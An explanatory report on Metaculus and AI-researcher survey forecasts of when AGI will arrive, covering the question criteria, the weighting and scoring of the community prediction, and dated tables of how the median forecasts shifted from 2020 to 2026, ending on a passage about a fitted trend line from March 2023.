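# Forecasts of AGI before and after GPT-4, on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers

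## Who was forecasting AGI when GPT-4 came out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across a wide range of tasks. Between early 2022 and late 2023, several well-known forecasts of its arrival moved many years earlier. By spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A year earlier they had expected it in the middle of 2057. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task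 by 2047, 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey a year before.

On 7 February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4 came out, Aldred (2023), in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines* shared a chart of forecasts by 1,128 people: 812 individual AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had made a detailed study of her own. They had reached no consensus. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later compared five kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that every group had shortened its estimates and that no group's forecasts seemed especially reliable.

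### A website, a survey and a set of test scores

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, enter probabilities on a question and change them at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent entries, and it scores users as questions close. Metaculus distinguishes its method from opinion polls, which have no right answer to score against, and from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome. Because the record is continuous, a reader can look up the forecast just before and just after a given release.

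That record has two weaknesses that matter for AGI. First, the group of forecasters changes. By The Decoder's count, the number of people forecasting the easier of the site's two AGI questions grew from about 20 to 747, so an earlier forecast date can mean that people changed their minds or that newcomers had different views. Second, the forecasts are scored very late, if at all. The harder question has a listed closing date of 24 December 2199, so any reputation for accuracy its forecasters have comes from other questions.

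AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, keeping most of the wording the same. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the organisers emailed about 4,271 authors from two large machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The 2023 survey drew on six venues. The respondents have first-hand knowledge of the technology but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, are not practised forecasters, and nobody scores their answers for accuracy.

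Forecasters have also predicted the best score that any AI system will reach on a particular test by a particular date. In 2021 and 2022, several groups did this for tests that GPT-4 later took. These forecasts don't give a date for AGI, but their accuracy is known within a year or two. They can therefore be used to check whether forecasters were keeping up with AI progress while their predicted dates for AGI were getting earlier.

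Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered a prediction of how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. Its engineers made the prediction by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the prediction closely matched the result at most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI added that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Outsiders had less information to forecast from, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it.

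### Releases and surveys, 2022 to 2023

In spring 2022 Google presented PaLM, a very large language model, its sister laboratory DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a smaller one trained on more text, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. AI Impacts then ran its second survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4, which takes images and text and answers in text, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). The third survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, journal version, October 2025).

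ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the last answer to the first survey and the first answer to the second. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues lists other developments from those months, including Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two public letters on AI safety with many signatories, and governments starting work on regulation. Respondents may have reacted to any of these. Comparing the two surveys can show that opinion moved over the whole period, but not how much of the change was due to GPT-4.

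The Metaculus record is more detailed, but a single before-and-after comparison has the same problem. The forecast fell from 2057 to 2031 over roughly the year up to spring 2023. Depending on the exact start date, that year includes some or all of the spring 2022 releases, as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only the dated forecasts from within that year can separate their effects.

### What a forecast date means

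A careful forecast of when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution, with 100% of the probability spread over all possible dates and the possibility that it never arrives. Adding up the probability from the present onwards gives a rising curve, which shows the chance of AGI by 2030, the higher chance by 2040, and so on. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. When a headline says that Metaculus "predicts AGI in 2031", the date is the median, and the same forecast gives an equal chance that AGI will come later or never.

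In August 2025, the median forecast on the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was July 2032. The cumulative probability reached 25% on 28 November 2027 and 75% in December 2041, and 1.4% of the probability lay beyond 2199. Half of the probability therefore fell within about fourteen years. Fewer than five of those years came before the median and more than nine after it, because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The researchers' 2023 forecast was wider still, with a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

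How far a median moves also depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose someone's curve rises by one percentage point a year around its middle. If that person becomes ten points more confident that AGI will arrive by any given year in that stretch, the median moves ten years earlier. If the curve rises five points a year, the same change moves the median only two years. A modest change in belief can therefore shift the median a lot, especially if the original forecast was vague.

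The 25% and 75% dates show how unsure forecasters are about when AGI will come. A confidence interval around a survey result shows how precisely the survey estimates the average respondent's view, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The 2023 survey had a narrower interval than the previous one because more people answered. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents had not come closer to agreeing with one another.

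Resolving a forecasting question means deciding, by criteria fixed in advance, whether an event has happened or what a value was. Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus, which compares the criteria to a legal contract. If the criteria turn out not to fit events, administrators can annul the question, which then goes unscored. The easier AGI question has its own rules, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces. A system can meet the criteria in a direct demonstration, or its developers can credibly state that it would. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes later. The survey has no such procedure, so no one will formally rule on how early or late the researchers' 2047 forecast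 was.

### Two tests, MMLU and MATH

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that anyone can use to score different models in the same way. Two benchmarks recur in the forecasts of 2021 and 2022.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from practice exams and other free sources. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, and people hired online without special training scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate of expert performance, 89.8%, is rough because it uses the 95th-percentile score for exams that published one and an educated guess for the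 others. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high school competitions. Guessing is harder on MATH because each problem requires a final answer, such as a fraction or an expression, that matches the correct one apart from differences in notation. Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Several university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

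*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* extended the trend of accuracy against model size and found that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach 40% on MATH. GPT-3 had about 10<sup>11</sup>. The paper concluded that larger models alone would not be enough and that progress would probably need new algorithms. This argument depends on the trend continuing, and the trend came from models that scored a few per cent at best. It was nonetheless the published expectation when other people began forecasting scores on MATH.

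### Whose AGI

AGI means something different in each forecast. Metaculus's easier question, on "weakly general" AI, is about a single system that passes four tests, including the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game. The harder question adds physical skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and a two-hour conversation, with images and audio files allowed, in which judges try to identify the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the harder question, includes the same conversation test. In spring 2023, Metaculus forecasts, many from the same users, put the weak system in January 2026 and the stronger one in October 2031, a gap of nearly six years due to the different requirements.

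AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than Metaculus's list of tests, since a system could pass them all and still cost more than a human at some jobs, such as plumbing. But HLMI only needs to be feasible, whereas Metaculus requires a system that someone has built and publicly announced. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The weak Metaculus question has no such clause, so its forecasters had to allow for wars, bans and economic collapse. The sixteen-year gap between the Metaculus forecast of October 2031 and the survey's forecast of 2047 is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers were more cautious than Metaculus users.

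Even within one survey, the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. In October 2023, 774 of the respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined median was 2116, about 70 years later than the median for machines that could do every task, although such machines would seem able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

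## What Metaculus asked and how it computes one date

Both Metaculus questions define AGI as a single software system that can pass four tests. The weak question, number 3479, opened on 18 January 2020 and is about a "weakly general" system. Its tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The strong question, number 5121, opened later in 2020, and its tests need only be ones that some people can pass.

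### The weak question

The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell them apart. Our World in Data's copy of the wording refers to a test that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that reserved this award for text-only conversation. The wording doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts or how many judges the system must fool.

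The system must also score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can resolve only by using common sense. In "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but if "tall" is changed to "small", "it" means the cupboard. The test can use the WinoGrande data set or a comparable one on which people score at least 90%.

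The system must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. It has to work from images of the exam pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams but can include other mathematics problems. Outsiders would struggle to check the limit on SAT exams, because developers train language models on huge collections of text and rarely list the contents.

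Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game awards points rarely, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Like the SAT test, this one limits how much practice the system may have. It may also delay resolution, because a company with a capable chatbot has little commercial interest in teaching it an old video game, and the question stays open unless someone tries or the developers credibly say that it could be done.

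### The strong question

The strong question's Turing test is a two-hour conversation with images and audio files. It is adversarial, meaning that the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. It is more lenient than the weak question's test in one respect, because under Metaculus's wording a single success is enough, provided that the site's administrators think the test was well designed.

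In the robotics test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The developers may supply a suitable robot body, but the system must do the work on its own. Again, one demonstration is enough.

The other two tests are benchmarks. On MMLU, the system must average 90% across all subjects and score at least 75% in each. Human experts are estimated to average about 90%, and GPT-4 scored slightly lower. A system with an excellent average would still fail if it scored below 75% in just one of the 57 subjects.

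On APPS, a set of programming problems, the system must solve 90% of those at the level of a job interview, measured by "top-1 strict accuracy". Top-1 means that only the system's first answer to each problem counts, rather than the best of several. Strict means that a program must pass every check on a problem to earn credit.

APPS came out in 2021 and the strong question opened in 2020, so someone must have added this test after forecasting began. Administrators can edit open questions, though Metaculus says they are very careful about changing the terms once people have made predictions. The earliest forecasts on the strong question may therefore have been made under somewhat different criteria.

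### One system, one ruling, one date

Both questions require a "unified" system, so four separate programs that each passed one test would not count. The system must be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to name the objects it sees while playing the game or building the car. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, not to test introspection as a further ability. Some cases would still be a matter of judgement, such as a language model that passes the weak question's exams but hands the video game to another program that it controls.

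The questions differ in who makes that judgement. On the weak question, the author and two AI experts vote only if people disagree about a system. The strong question is decided by whichever comes first: a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the panel. The panel could therefore declare that AGI had arrived before anyone had run all the tests. In both cases the author picks the two experts. Both questions can stay open until the end of 2199, so the author may no longer be available to vote. If a judge named in a question is unavailable, Metaculus's general rules allow the site to choose a replacement.

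Both questions resolve to the date when a qualifying system is first publicly described. Outsiders can check that date, but only the developers would know when the system first worked. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noted in March 2023 that the forecasts are for when such systems become publicly known, which may be later than when they exist. If a company built a qualifying system in 2029 and kept it secret until 2031, the question would resolve to 2031. Forecasters must therefore allow for secrecy and slow releases as well as technical progress.

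### From many forecasts to one date

Each forecaster enters a full probability distribution over dates. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, users move sliders to set the peak and spread of a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. They can combine up to five such curves with different weights. Someone who expects AGI either around 2030 or not before 2060 can enter a distribution with two peaks. The page shows the user's median, the quartiles (the 25% and 75% dates) and any probability outside the question's range.

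Metaculus then computes the community prediction as follows:

1. It keeps the latest forecast from each person, leaving out any that people have withdrawn. By default it also leaves out bots.
2. It numbers the remaining n forecasts from the oldest (k = 1) to the newest (k = n).
3. It gives forecast number k a weight proportional to e<sup>√k</sup>.
4. It combines the weighted distributions into one and displays the median of the result, with the quartiles beside it.

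The weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on their age in days. On a quiet question, a forecast from last year may still be among the newest. With 300 forecasts, the formula gives these shares:

| Forecasts, out of 300 | Share of all forecasts | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| The newest one | 0.3% | 3% |
| The newest 17 | 6% | 41% |
| The newest 60 | 20% | 86% |
| The oldest 150 | 50% | 0.4% |

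Suppose the 240 older forecasters each see a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, and the 60 newest each see a 60% chance. With equal weights, the combined chance would be 36% and the median would fall after 2040. With Metaculus's weights, the combined chance would be 56% and the median would fall before 2040, although four out of five forecasters think AGI is unlikely by then.

According to Metaculus, it takes roughly √n new or updated forecasts to change the prediction substantially, or about 17 when n, the number of forecasters, is 300. The prediction therefore responds quickly to news without jumping whenever one person enters something odd. But it isn't the opinion of a fixed group, because a small number of new forecasters can move it. If ten people joined those 300, they would immediately hold 26% of the weight. By spring 2023, when The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weak question, the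 newest 36 or so would have held half the weight.

The community prediction can move when nobody changes their mind. Users can "reaffirm" an old forecast, which restores its weight by making it one of the newest, or withdraw it. In Metaculus's example of a yes-or-no question, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%.

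Metaculus now automatically withdraws forecasts that their owners neither update nor reaffirm, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. The weak question runs for 180 years, so a forecast from 2020 would expire in about 2038. Old forecasts therefore stay in the calculation, but the weighting gives most of them almost no influence.

Reporting the median rather than the mean is a choice. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* criticises it for questions about the size of an epidemic, because a planner who wants to know how many cases to expect would care about the mean. In 2022 the community's median for monkeypox infections that year was about 248,000, but its distribution had a long upper tail, and the author calculated a mean of about 1.7 million. In the discussion below the post, a reader said a mean would be silly for the weak AGI question, and the author agreed that the median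 matters much more for dates. One reading of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027 and 1.5% of the probability after 2200. Even if that 1.5% all fell in 2200, it would add more than two and a half years to the mean, and if part of it stands for "never", there is no mean date.

The tails of these distributions probably deserve less trust than the middle. *Metaculus and medians* suggests that forecasters probably pay attention to the quartiles, which the site shows them, and hardly think about what their curves imply further out. Another snapshot of the Metaculus forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a 0.4% chance that weak AGI had been announced before 27 March 2020, which is more likely a side effect of smooth curves than anyone's considered view.

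The community prediction weights forecasters only by how recent their forecasts are, so a newcomer has as much influence as someone with a long record of accuracy. Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a separate "Metaculus Prediction" that gave more weight to better forecasters. On yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Those questions could be scored within a few years, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method would do on AGI.

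### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus scores are designed so that people do best, on average, by entering what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score on a date question is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecaster put on the date that turns out to be right. A narrow forecast therefore gains many points if it is right and loses many if it is wrong. Metaculus reports this score in two forms, a Baseline score that compares the forecast with a flat distribution over the whole range and a Peer score that compares it with everyone else's forecasts.

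An AGI forecaster can collect little of that reward. Metaculus averages a person's score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. The rule is meant for questions such as whether people will land on the Moon before 2030, where only a "yes" can come early. Without it, forecasters could enter a high probability at first, score well if the landing happened soon, and lower it later. The rule sharply limits scores on the weak AGI question. If weak AGI were announced on 2 May 2027, the question would have been open for a little over seven of its 180 scheduled years, or 4%. The highest Baseline score that Metaculus allows on a date question is 183, so a perfect forecast from the first day would earn about 7 points. As of November 2023, the median score on questions with numbers or dates was 14.

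Accuracy medals take even longer, and nobody will win one for the weak question until about 2200, even if AGI arrives this decade. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close, even if it closes early. For the weak question, that period is about 180 years. Without this rule, optimists would look misleadingly good. If ten questions could each resolve "yes" this week or "no" in five years, someone who forecast 99% on all of them would have a perfect record next week, because the failures would not have counted yet.

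Metaculus awards medals every year for writing questions and comments, so people can earn them without waiting for a question to resolve. A popular long-term question earns its author credit each year that it attracts forecasters. When Metaculus replaced its old points in late 2023, *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* said the new Baseline ranking rewards people for sharing more accurate predictions. Forecasting dozens of short-term questions would improve a person's rank more than keeping an AGI forecast up to date. The old points, used during 2022 and most of 2023, also rewarded beating both chance and other users.

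AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* also notes that a market cannot reward a correct bet if the event prevents the payout, and that many people believe human-level AI might lead to human extinction. Metaculus rewards forecasters with reputation rather than money, but reputation would be no more useful than money after extinction.

These incentives are so weak that people have little reason to lie or to keep a forecast current. Those who do update probably follow AI closely or have just read news about it, and the recency weights give them most of the influence. Their forecasts are also not independent, because Metaculus hides the community prediction only for a short time after a question opens, and warns that people can get decent scores by copying it.

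### Why the two dates need not add up

In a third question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. A superintelligent system could presumably pass the strong question's tests, so the time from weak to strong AGI should be no longer than the time from weak AGI to superintelligence.

The published medians appear to break this rule. In March 2023 they put weak AGI a little over two years away and strong AGI about ten, and a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* called the forecasts inconsistent with the superintelligence question. The table compares later readings of the weak question (1,554 forecasters) and the strong question (1,421) with 283 people's answers to the question by casens. The readings are undated and may be some months apart.

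| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap between the two dates | Forecast time from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Sept 2025 | June 2027 | 21 months | 12 months |
| Median | Dec 2026 | Nov 2031 | 60 months | 42 months |
| 75% | Oct 2029 | April 2042 | 151 months | 142 months |

Later, with 332 forecasters, the median time to superintelligence was down to 32.6 months.

Another commenter attributed the mismatch to "Difference in criteria", and someone replied that the criteria still imply the rule. The first view has some merit, because the strong question requires a robot that can build a model car, and a system might be superintelligent in its reasoning without being able to control such a robot. But Metaculus has a separate forecast for a superintelligent "oracle", presumably a system that only answers questions, with a median of 22.4 months. That suggests the main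 question is about a broader system, which should be able to build the car.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. The gap between two median dates can differ from the median gap. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which weak and strong AGI arrive in 2028 and 2029, in 2029 and 2043, or in 2043 and 2044. The median dates are 2029 and 2043, fourteen years apart, but the median gap is one year because the gap is one year in two of the three futures. Someone who believed this could also expect superintelligence within two years of weak AGI without contradicting themselves.

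The mean time between two events equals the difference between their mean dates, which is not generally true of medians. The superintelligence forecast allows a much longer gap than its median suggests, because 10.7% of its probability is on more than 600 months. Its mean is at least 98 months, even with all the probability in each range placed at the lowest value, while the two median dates are 60 months apart. This does not show that the forecasts are consistent, because the mean dates for weak and strong AGI are also later than their medians and can't be calculated without knowing how the probability after 2199 is distributed.

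The forecasts also come from different people. At least 1,138 of the 1,421 people who forecast strong AGI had given no answer on superintelligence. Each person's beliefs could be consistent even if the combined forecasts contradict each other. Because recent forecasts get more weight, the most influential forecasters also differ between questions. Metaculus can put closely related questions on one page to help users keep their answers consistent, but these three have separate pages. And nobody can profit by correcting a mismatch, as a trader might on a prediction market.

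## How the Metaculus dates moved, 2020 to 2026

Metaculus displays the history of each community prediction as a graph. The dated figures below come from people who recorded what the site showed on a particular day, and from saved copies of its pages. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, keeps some of these copies. A copy can show a forecast older than the date it was saved, so the tables order copies without a reliable date by their number of forecasters, which rises as people join.

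### The weak question

The weak date had moved by well over a decade before ChatGPT existed. In early 2020, when only about 20 people had entered forecasts, it stood at 2050. It fell to 2033 later that year and was back in the 2040s by 2021. In April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that it had dropped from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). This was the sharpest correction in the question's two years, but he warned against exaggerating it, since the forecast had only returned to a level it had reached in 2020.

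The Decoder's spring 2023 article gives October 2042 as the forecast date for weak AGI "about a year" earlier. That forecast must be from before the April drop.

New Savanna recorded the Metaculus median repeatedly in 2022. At about 2 pm on 19 April it was November 2032, less than three hours later it was 14 June 2032, and early the next morning it was 6 February 2032. The median had moved about nine months earlier in under sixteen hours, so small differences between readings mean little during a busy week. By 19 June the date was 9 January 2029, and over the following two weeks it moved later, to 21 March 2029.

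The last reading before ChatGPT came out was 2028, as of 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) gives the date on 9 December, nine days after the release, as 30 October 2027, and concludes that ChatGPT had changed the forecast little, if at all. Hadshar gives only the year, so the date moved earlier by somewhere between two and fourteen months.

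The careers essay *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* cites a Metaculus median of July 2027, which fits only the weak AGI question. The reading probably dates from around January 2023, before GPT-4's release, because the essay apparently counts January 2029 as six years away. On 24 March 2023, ten days after the release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* put weak AGI "a little over two years" away, or around the middle of 2025. The Decoder gave a date of January 2026 that same spring. The prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a date of 18 October 2025 from the day the market was created, but that day is unknown.

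| Date of reading | Median | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | The Decoder |
| Later in 2020 | 2033 | about 13 | New Savanna, quoting Alexander |
| Before mid-April 2022 | October 2042 | 20.5 | The Decoder |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | about 11 | New Savanna, quoting Alexander |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 | New Savanna |
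| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 | Hadshar |
| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT released* | | |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 | New Savanna |
| About January 2023 | July 2027 | 4.5 | *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* |
| *14 March 2023* | *GPT-4 released* | | |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | just over 2 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
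| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 | The Decoder |
| Undated, 1,516 forecasters | 12 November 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Undated, 1,523 forecasters | 21 October 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Undated, 1,554 forecasters | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| By July 2025, 1,663 forecasters | 2 May 2027 | about 1.8 | Metaculus |
| By 31 August 2025, 1,674 forecasters | 19 April 2027 | about 1.6 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
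| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 | Metaculus |

The weak date moved nearly 17 years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2026. It had moved about 14 years by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and roughly one more by January 2023. It moved another year and a half, or two years if the 24 March reading is the better one, between January and spring 2023. GPT-4 came out during that interval, but there was also other news over several weeks, so two years is a generous estimate of GPT-4's effect on this question.

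These proportions depend on the starting point. The October 2042 forecast was near the peak of the 2021 rise. Starting from the 2020 forecast of 2033, the date fell by only about seven years in total, four or five of them before ChatGPT and two or three after.

### The strong question

The strong question's date fell by more years than the weak question's, and a larger share of the drop came after ChatGPT. The Decoder's earlier figure, mid-2057, seems to come from the same time as its October 2042 figure for the weak question, so it probably also predates the April drop. The median was 2039 by 11 October 2022, according to a review of AGI forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, and Hadshar gives 2040 for 31 October. The difference may be just rounding.

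| Date of reading | Median | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 | The Decoder |
| 11 October 2022, 314 forecasters | 2039 | about 17 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | about 18 | Hadshar |
| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT released* | | |
| *14 March 2023* | *GPT-4 released* | | |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | about 10 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
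| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 | The Decoder |
| Undated, 1,421 forecasters | November 2031 | | Metaculus |
| Undated, 1,437 forecasters | 1 January 2032 | | Metaculus |
| Undated, 1,499 forecasters | 4 April 2030 | | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 to 7 | 80,000 Hours |
| By 9 August 2025, 1,741 forecasters | July 2032 | about 7 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
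| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 6.4 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 4 | Metaculus |

The December 2024 reading may belong before or after any of the undated ones.

The forecast date for the strong question moved roughly 26 years earlier, and about 17 years of that shift came before ChatGPT. The other nine came between 31 October 2022 and spring 2023, most of them by 24 March. There is no dated reading of the question between 31 October and 24 March, so it is impossible to say how much of the nine-year shift came before GPT-4.

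The nine years also look smaller when converted into probabilities. Epoch AI's table for 11 October 2022 gives a 29% chance of strong AGI by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI filled in some of its table by fitting a curve. They imply a chance of a little over 30% by October 2031. By spring 2023, when October 2031 became the median, that chance had risen to 50%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the winter's other events together added less than 20 percentage points.

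Most of the movement since 2022 has been in the later part of the distribution. In October 2022 the 25% date was around 2029, based on interpolation between Epoch AI's figures of 10% for 2025 and 29% for 2030. By October 2026 it had moved about a year earlier, to March 2028. The 75% date moved from some time after 2050 to October 2036. Forecasters on Metaculus already took early AGI seriously in 2022, and since then they have mostly given up the idea that it might take until late in the century.

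Other careful forecasters at the time expected later dates than Metaculus users did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, let people update their forecasts until 31 October 2022, which is why Hadshar's post gives the Metaculus reading for that day. Participants forecast when a single system would pass much the same tests as in the strong question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. That task is harder than the weak question's and easier than the strong one's, so a Metaculus user might have expected a date between 2028 and 2040. The median forecast was 2060 among the tournament's superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, and 2046 among its experts.

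### Calendar dates and years remaining

The forecast date for strong AGI fell by 17 years before ChatGPT, from 2057 to 2040, and by 9 years after it, from 2040 to 2031. The time remaining halved in each period, from 35 years to about 18 and then to 8.5. On the weak question, it fell from 20.5 years to between 5 and 6, and then to 2.8. Measured by proportional change in the time remaining, the months after ChatGPT account for about half of the strong question's change and over a third of the weak question's. Measured in calendar years, they account for a third and a sixth.

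Someone planning a career or a law needs a calendar date, but measuring the changes in calendar years exaggerates the early falls, because distant medians move easily. Ratios partly correct for that.

The number of years until a forecast date shrinks as time passes, even if the date itself doesn't change. 80,000 Hours writes in a chart caption that the average Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years to five in four years, but four years of that 45-year drop are due to the passage of time. The 50-year starting point may also be unusual, because early forecasts on these questions were few and unstable.

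After spring 2023, the difference between the forecast date and the years remaining matters more. The date for weak AGI moved from January 2026 to June 2028, but weak AGI was forecast to be a little over two years away in March 2023 and two years away in October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. From October 2025 to June 2026, the date moved later by about one day per day. The later date alone therefore doesn't show that forecasters had become more sceptical.

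A forecast date that stays the same number of years away still implies a change of opinion. According to *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, the weak forecast around January 2023 gave a 25% chance of AGI before August 2024 and a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029. Suppose a forecaster held exactly this view and then learned only that no qualifying system had appeared by August 2024. The forecaster would drop the 25% and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of AGI, which is 25% plus half of 75%. The old forecast gave only 59% by January 2029, so the new median would be later than that.

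The community median was instead May 2027 in the copy from July 2025. The passage of time alone can't explain that date. Either forecasters had seen things that made them expect AGI sooner than their old curves implied, or the people forecasting had changed.

Some of the forecast probability now falls on dates that have already passed. According to the same essay, the early 2023 forecast gave a 9% chance that the weak question had "already resolved". In the October 2026 copy, the 25% date was 23 September 2026. This may be reasonable, because the question can resolve to a past date if an existing system turns out to qualify. Some of this probability may also come from smooth forecast curves that extend into the past.

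Between June and October 2026 both dates moved earlier again, the weak one by more than nine months and the strong one by two years and three months. The strong question's drop was its largest between consecutive dated readings since early 2023. The weak question gained 65 comments in those four months, compared with 25 in the three months before. The gap between the two dates was 69 months in spring 2023 and 68 in October 2025, but had shrunk to 38 by October 2026.

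The undated copies are a reason not to read much into any one change of this size. The weak question's median moved ten months earlier between the copies with 1,523 and 1,554 forecasters, although only 31 people had joined. Between two copies of the strong question, 62 people joined and the median moved 21 months earlier, but by August 2025 it had moved later again by more than two years.

### The regression of March 2023

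The day after those first post-GPT-4 readings circulated, a user called Gabe M commented on the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* with a plot of the strong question's history and a straight line fitted to it. The line fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year. Gabe M extended it and found that the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025.

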